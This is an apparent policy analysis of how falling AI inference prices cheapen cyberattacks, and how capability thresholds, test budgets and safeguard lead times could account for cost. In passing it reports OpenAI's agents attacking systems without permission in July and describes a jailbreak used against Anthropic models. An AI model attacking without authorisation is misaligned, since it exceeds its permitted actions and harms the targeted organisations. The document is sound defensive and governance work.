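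Two of these models gained much more on attack, while GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. Giving DeepSeek v4 Flash twice the full budget on the defence tasks raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers explain that an attacking agent can use extra money to recover from false starts, but a defending agent that has missed the crucial evidence often spends it on more unhelpful searches.

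The defence scores are also inflated, because the logs and questions have been public for years. Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing the logs. The costs leave out computing infrastructure and the time of the analysts who would check the answers. Their time is part of the defenders' own F and could easily cost more than 31 cents per question.

In *A Mythos moment?*, a July 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues argue that the costs are asymmetric because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Cheaper tools can therefore favour attackers even if both sides adopt them at the same speed. Defenders may also have to spend more on computing as attacks become more frequent.

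The bulletin estimates that a full attack using 100 million tokens costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap models. These figures are probably much too high. At list prices, 100 million Mythos tokens cost that much only if a quarter to three-quarters of them are output and the rest get no discount for rereading stored text. Agents mostly reread stored text, and AISI's figures imply a cost of only about $425. However, the bulletin's estimates leave out failed attempts, which would raise the cost. The argument about asymmetry doesn't depend on the exact amounts, but a forecaster shouldn't use them as a starting cost.

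The bulletin also has evidence that defenders are responding. Firefox's developers fixed six times as many security flaws per month after Mythos Preview was announced. Critical flaws published for all software rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that such counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

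### Organisations that are slow to update

Cheaper searching could eventually favour defenders, because a piece of software has a limited number of flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 result that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one, independently of each other. Attackers can use any flaw they find, unless the defenders have also found it and the organisation has installed the fix. The table compares an organisation that installs every fix in time with one that installs only a third of them.

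| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the organisation installs every fix | Usable flaws if it installs a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 42 |
| 90% | 9 | 63 |
| 99% | 1 | 66 |

As searching gets cheaper, attackers and defenders both find more flaws. The diligent organisation goes through a dangerous period and then becomes safer, while the slow one just becomes more exposed. The model is too simple to predict how long the dangerous period lasts, partly because developers keep adding code with new flaws.

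Many organisations are slow to adopt basic security measures. Murphy and Stone, who call them "trailing-edge organizations", cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Spending little on security may have been sensible when skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes each extra attack cheaper, these organisations lose that protection, even though their own systems haven't changed.

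Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes the same argument about "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert attack today because experts have more valuable targets, not because it defends itself well. Irregular advises limiting what an intruder can do after getting in, which lowers V as well as p. This could make an organisation unprofitable to attack even if it can't keep up with updates.

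### Are attackers moving to less valuable targets?

Some attacks in 2026 seem to fit the break-even rule. The victims of the $50 break-ins were mainly online stores, and one site, run by the appliance maker SharkNinja, contained only product support information. A skilled person would hardly have spent a day breaking into it. At about $4 per attempt, the hacker could afford to try sites that turned out to be worthless. The companies in the Cursor case included an Italian manufacturer and a Scottish firm that certifies helicopter landing sites.

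It isn't clear that these attacks made a profit. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took from the websites, and TechRadar reports that the hacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems in order to steal money later. The $50 therefore covers the break-in but not the theft. If the theft costs another $500 per site in human work, cheaper inference will make little difference to whether such campaigns are profitable.

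Experts think autonomous attacks are becoming more common. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who attributes the increase mainly to better tools. If she is right, attacks could keep increasing even if prices stopped falling. Another expert in the article says AI agents have fundamentally changed the economics of attacks, but his evidence is the same $50 campaign.

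A few campaigns can't show whether small organisations now make up a larger share of victims. The breach counts that Aldasoro and colleagues reproduce rose sharply in 2025, but the counts end that year, before the price cuts and new models of 2026, and they sort breaches by method, not by the victim's size or value. To test the prediction, investigators would need to compare attack rates for small and large organisations over time, including failed attacks. Otherwise, a rise in breaches at small organisations could mean that their defences had fallen behind.

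## When should capability thresholds be set if the price keeps falling?

Breach records may eventually show whether cheaper AI has endangered small organisations, but waiting for that proof would leave no time to prepare. Developers and regulators try to act earlier by setting capability thresholds. Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do but not what it costs, so a model's rating can stay the same while the attacks it can already carry out become cheap enough to run by the thousand.

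### What the thresholds say about cost

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for instance by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

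Neither definition includes a price. OpenAI considers cost earlier, when it decides which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be new, meaning that it could not have been caused at that scale, by that kind of attacker or "for that cost" with the tools of about 2021. An old attack that becomes far cheaper can therefore meet this criterion. The High threshold may also depend on cost indirectly, because expense is a bottleneck. Carrying out an attack successfully 10,000 times would cost $50 million at $5,000 per success, but $500,000 at $50 per success.

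OpenAI tests a version of each model that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best scaffolds available, but its framework sets no budget in dollars or tokens for these tests. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. It starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision, but the framework doesn't specify how much time that work needs.

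OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. Its middle cyber tier closely follows the High threshold but adds that the model must give substantial help to "small organizations", which at least hints at an attacker's budget. The framework also calls for safety margins. For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

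Both documents are mainly about severe harm. The governance framework's examples are a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. Ten thousand thefts of $10,000 each would cost victims $100 million, but each theft would fall far below the $1 billion example. Thresholds set for catastrophes can therefore miss the kind of harm that falling prices make most likely.

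Google DeepMind has come closest to setting a threshold based on cost. The February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* included a cyber threshold for models that cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 edition replaced this with one based on additional expected harm at a severe scale. Before version 3, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them.

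The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers define their own risk tiers for cyber attacks. Under the code, they should include a safety margin and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. A developer could base this estimate partly on price trends, but the code doesn't set a price at which an attack becomes dangerous.

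### How OpenAI came to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert judgement and a few days of internal tests. It immediately tightened security around the model and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

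The final rating came on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. On this test, Astra ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer output tokens, and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

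The expert assessments are the most directly relevant to the definition, because both benchmarks start from flaws that someone else has found. The assessments still left room for judgement, since the definition refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described results on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI mentioned Astra's token efficiency but reported no cost per success. Under the definition, the rating would have been the same whether each exploit cost $50 or $50,000.

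The rating also gives some idea of how long a developer takes to put its own safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The process took 25 days from the first warning to the final rating.

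Earlier warnings had also left little time. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's models had improved their score on a capture-the-flag exercise from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, about two months after the warning, and rated Astra Critical seven months later.

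### Acting before the price becomes harmful

Suppose an attack starts to do serious harm when a success costs H, and safeguards take L years to put in place. If work on them starts when a success costs C, they will be ready when it costs C ÷ d^L, where d is the annual decline factor. They are ready in time only if this is still at least H. The work must therefore start by the time the cost has fallen to

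**C = H × d^L**

This lead-time rule follows arithmetically from the formula for falling costs, and no developer or regulator appears to have adopted it as a standard. The table applies the rule to a harmful price of $10, the point where inference becomes trivially cheap for an attack with $100 of other costs.

| Time that safeguards need | Slow rate (2) | Middle rate (5) | Fast rate (13) | 40-fold a year |
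|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $12 | $15 | $19 | $25 |
| 18 months | $28 | $112 | $469 | $2,530 |
| 3 years | $80 | $1,250 | $22,000 | $640,000 |

If safeguards take three months to put in place, how fast the cost falls hardly matters, because starting when it reaches about twice the harmful price is early enough at any rate up to 13. If they take 18 months, the right time to start depends heavily on the rate. Starting at a cost of $200 would leave ample time at the middle rate but would be more than four months too late at the fast one.

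A 40-fold annual fall is very unlikely to last three years, so plans shouldn't be based on the $640,000 figure. If the cost instead falls 13-fold in the first year and 5-fold a year after that, work on safeguards that take 18 months should start when the cost reaches about $290.

For the V8 exploit that cost $500 in May 2026, the middle rate gives a starting date of about April 2027. At the fast rate, the cost would fall to the $469 trigger within ten days of being measured. At 40-fold a year, the cost was already below the trigger for that rate when researchers measured it.

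Some safeguards take longer to put in place than others. OpenAI needed weeks to strengthen the controls around Astra, but it can't install security updates on other people's computers, and getting organisations to replace old equipment or adopt two-factor authentication can take years. A developer might therefore reasonably wait until an attack costs $20 before tightening its own restrictions, while a government that wants small businesses to be ready may need to start when the same attack costs over $1,000.

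### Testing now with a future attacker's budget

The same reasoning gives evaluators a budget for their tests. If prices fall by a factor of d each year, a budget of B will buy as much in L years as B × d^L buys now. To see what an attacker with B will be able to do then, evaluators should test with

**B × d^L**

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65 (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The best public model completed more than half of the attack, and none completed all of it. To learn now what £65 will buy in 18 months, evaluators would have to spend about £730 if prices fall at the middle rate, or £3,050 if they fall at the fast one.

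As prices fall, an attacker could spend the same budget on longer attempts or on more of them. If one attempt succeeds 5% of the time, 11 independent attempts give a 43% chance of at least one success, and 47 give a 91% chance. An attack that looks unreliable on today's budget could therefore become fairly reliable on the same budget within 18 months, even if the best model becomes no more capable.

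However, spending more on today's model may not reproduce what a later model can do, because the later model may have an ability that today's lacks. For the public models that stalled at V8's sandbox, a budget 47 times larger might have produced little except more failures. A success on the larger budget is therefore good evidence that the attack will become affordable, but a failure doesn't show that it will stay out of reach.

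Testing everything this way would also be expensive. A $10,000 set of tests would cost $112,000 at the middle rate and $469,000 at the fast rate. Evaluators could save most of this by using the larger budget only on tasks where the model was still making progress when it hit the normal limit. They could also run a few tasks at several budgets and check whether the success rate keeps rising.

### Should a threshold take account of cost?

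People who accept this arithmetic could still disagree about what a threshold should measure. The main candidates are the most a model can do regardless of cost, what the capability would cost a plausible attacker, and how much the model improves on tools attackers already have.

Falling prices are one reason to base thresholds on peak capability. Once an attack is possible for $20,000, the most important uncertainty is resolved, and the remaining question is mostly when it will become cheap. Some attackers don't need to wait, since a government may willingly pay $20,000 for a single exploit, and one attack on the right target can cause severe harm. Peak capability is also the relevant measure when a model attacks without anyone's permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The developer was already paying for the computing, so the danger didn't depend on what the attack would have cost an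 outside criminal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly begins its list of protections with sealed environments during research, before any customer can buy the model.

The main objection to this approach is that it treats rare, expensive attacks the same as cheap, widely available ones. At the middle rate, an attack's price takes 4.7 years to fall from $20,000 to $10. If a developer applies its strictest rules from the start, defenders may lose a useful tool for years before ordinary criminals could have afforded to misuse it. Once every new model has the top rating, defenders also can't use the rating to tell which attacks to expect in large numbers.

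Supporters can reply that crossing the threshold can start the work on safeguards without triggering every restriction at once. The developer can then decide how strictly to apply the safeguards as the cost falls. This seems right for attacks that could do severe harm even if carried out only a few times. It helps less with mass crime, where the number of attacks matters more than the difficulty of the hardest one.

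A threshold based on cost is designed to address mass crime. A capability that is harmless to small firms when it costs $5,000 can ruin them when it costs $50. Governments can also act on a price. A hospital learns more from a forecast that an attack will cost less than $100 by next spring than from a statement that a model has reached a certain tier. OpenAI already considers cost when it decides whether a harm is new, so measuring cost at the threshold would extend a principle the company has accepted.

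A cost threshold is easy to cross without noticing. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment after a significant change in how it offers a model, such as publishing its weights or adding major features. A price cut isn't among the framework's examples, although the 80% cut to Luna's price in July lowered it as much in one day as the middle rate would in a year. A developer could also keep a model above the threshold by charging more for it, while a competitor sold the same capability for less. And nobody knows exactly what attackers are willing to spend.

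Most of these problems have practical answers. Evaluators can use the lowest price at which anyone sells the capability and add the margin that the lead-time rule gives. They can also publish results for several budgets, such as $10, $1,000 and $100,000, instead of guessing at one. But a cost threshold still doesn't account for attackers with a great deal of money, so it can't replace a threshold on peak capability.

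The argument for measuring improvement over existing tools is that restricting a model achieves nothing if attackers can do the same with something else. This improvement was disputed in June 2026, when the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's restrictions, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Riegler and colleagues point out that the two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do and had no shared way to settle it.

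Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool gets an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold (the software around it) and no extra expert help. Riegler and colleagues favour this kind of comparison and add that evaluators should test the model together with its scaffold.

A threshold based on improvement over the best existing tool can miss a large total fall in cost, because each new model resets the baseline. Suppose each new model cuts the cost of an attack by 30% compared with the best tool already available, and a developer considers that too small an improvement to matter. After ten such models, the attack costs about 1/35 as much, although no single model crossed the threshold. OpenAI's criterion for new harms avoids this by comparing models with the tools of about 2021. But a fixed baseline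 can overstate the risk a new model adds, because it can include abilities that any attacker can now download.

Evaluators can use both comparisons for different decisions. The fixed comparison shows how much more dangerous attackers have become, which defenders need to know. The moving comparison shows whether restricting a particular model would make a difference. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Without those conditions, each developer could point to the others' models as a reason to drop its own safeguards.

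The three measures are compatible, and a developer that already tests for peak capability could add the other two at little expense. Cost per success is the more urgent addition because it is the only one of the three that changes when a provider cuts its prices. Evaluators already record most of the data needed to calculate it.

### How long society has to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University describes an "adaptation buffer", the period after a capability first appears in a leading model and before it spreads to almost everyone. She argues that society should use this period to strengthen its defences, because attempts to stop the spread altogether are unlikely to work for long.

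Price projections suggest that the length of the buffer depends on how much an attacker is willing to pay. For the V8 exploit, it lasts about half a year for someone willing to pay $500, but until about October 2028 at the middle rate for someone who needs the cost to fall to $10. Defenders of valuable targets therefore have much less time than defenders of ordinary ones. Defenders of ordinary targets might wrongly conclude from the first attacks that they had escaped the danger.

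Pilz, Heim and Brown studied the cost of training models in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), but much of their reasoning also applies to the cost of running them. They describe two effects of more efficient computing: more people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and those with the most computing power can develop more advanced capabilities than before (the performance effect). Large developers will therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and they can use their test results to warn everyone else.

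The performance effect could help defenders stay ahead of attackers if defenders can use the leading models and install fixes in time. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

High running costs can make the buffer longer. Ord gives the example of a model that needs 100 times as much computing per task as an equally capable one, so its developer could at first apply it to only 1% as many tasks on the same chips. He notes that policymakers could see the system demonstrated and researchers could study it before it had large effects. An expensive attack demonstrated in a laboratory is a useful warning for the same reason.

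OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and warns that the advantage may be temporary. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gives an idea of how much work defenders could have to do in that time. OpenAI said in November that the model had helped it develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It had reported 304 critical findings to the kernel's developers, along with proposed fixes. These are the company's own figures, and the lead time defenders need also includes the time users take to install the fixes.

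### Too early or too late

Acting early also has drawbacks. In the June episode, Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, about three weeks after imposing it, once its own researchers had tested the safeguards and found them very strong.

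False alarms can also make people ignore true ones. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some developers warn about dangerous models partly to attract attention in a race for investment. People can later check a warning that specifies a task, a cost and a date, so it is harder to dismiss as marketing. OpenAI's December 2025 warning was specific enough to check, and the company's models reached High within about two months.

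Many safeguards are less burdensome than a ban. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' behaviour in research adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. If customers paid a 20% surcharge, falling prices would offset it in about six weeks at the middle rate, or three months at the slow one. Lost work is a more serious problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's extra checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive ones.

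Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The price projection can turn this dilemma into a date, if someone is willing to say how much worse it is to be late. Suppose a month without safeguards after the price becomes harmful does k times as much damage as a month of unnecessary safeguards. Delaying them by a month saves one month's cost if the harmful price hasn't arrived, and does k times that much damage if it has. The two balance when the probability that the price is already harmful reaches

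**1 ÷ (k + 1)**

The table applies this to the $500 V8 exploit, with a harmful price of $10 and safeguards that take 18 months. It uses the same uncertainty about the starting cost and the rate as the earlier projection.

| Damage from a month late, compared with a month early | Probability at which safeguards should be ready | Ready by | Start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | October 2028 | April 2027 |
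| 3 times as much | 25% | February 2028 | August 2026 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | September 2027 | March 2026 |

If having a safeguard late is nine times as bad as having it early, work on it should have started before researchers published the $500 figure. If the two are equally bad, there is still time. This ratio, k, depends on the safeguard. For a total ban on a useful model, a month of unnecessary protection does a lot of harm, so k may be close to 1. Faster security updates would be worth having even if AI stopped improving, so k is much higher and there is little reason to wait.

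This favours starting cheap, reversible work early and delaying restrictions that harm defenders. A developer can build and test a restriction without switching it on. Activating it then requires much less lead time, so the developer can wait for better evidence before doing so.

### How often to recalculate the cost

A cost estimate goes out of date at a predictable rate. If users of an estimate can tolerate an error of a factor m, they need a new one after

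**ln(m) ÷ ln(d)** years

To keep the error below a factor of 2, evaluators should recalculate every 12 months at the slow rate, every 5 months at the middle rate and every 3 months at the fast rate. Since costs tend to fall fastest at first, a sensible schedule is to recalculate every 3 months for the first year and every 5 or 6 months after that.

Existing schedules are close to this. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. In six months, prices fall 2.2-fold at the middle rate and 3.6-fold at the fast one. Under its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest a model after every three months of further training or every sixfold increase in effective compute. Both schedules are for reviewing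 capability or risk, but evaluators could update the cost estimate at the same time.

The time between reviews also belongs in the lead-time rule. The cost may pass the trigger the day after a review, and nobody will notice until the next one. If reviews are R years apart, the trigger should therefore be

**H × d^(L + R)**

If the harmful price is $10 and the lead time is 18 months, reviewing every six months raises the trigger at the middle rate from $112 to $250, while reviewing every three months raises it only to $167. At the fast rate, the trigger is about $1,690 with six-month reviews and $890 with three-month reviews. More frequent reviews let a developer wait longer before restricting anything, which may be worth more than the reviews cost.

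Prices often drop in a single day, so evaluators should recalculate the cost on a schedule and also after a large price cut, a new model that can do the task, a much better scaffold or the release of an equally capable open-weight model. A new model or scaffold requires a new test, but after a price cut anyone can recalculate the cost from the new prices if the evaluators have published the success rate and the number of tokens of each type.

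Repeated tests eventually leak into training data, and OpenAI feared this had happened with ExploitBench. It switched to newer flaws, which measure capability better but may be easier or harder than the old ones, so prices from the two sets can't be compared directly. Evaluators can correct for this by running the same model on both sets when they switch. If the model costs $40 per success on the old set and $60 on the new one, they can multiply later prices by two-thirds to compare them with the earlier ones.
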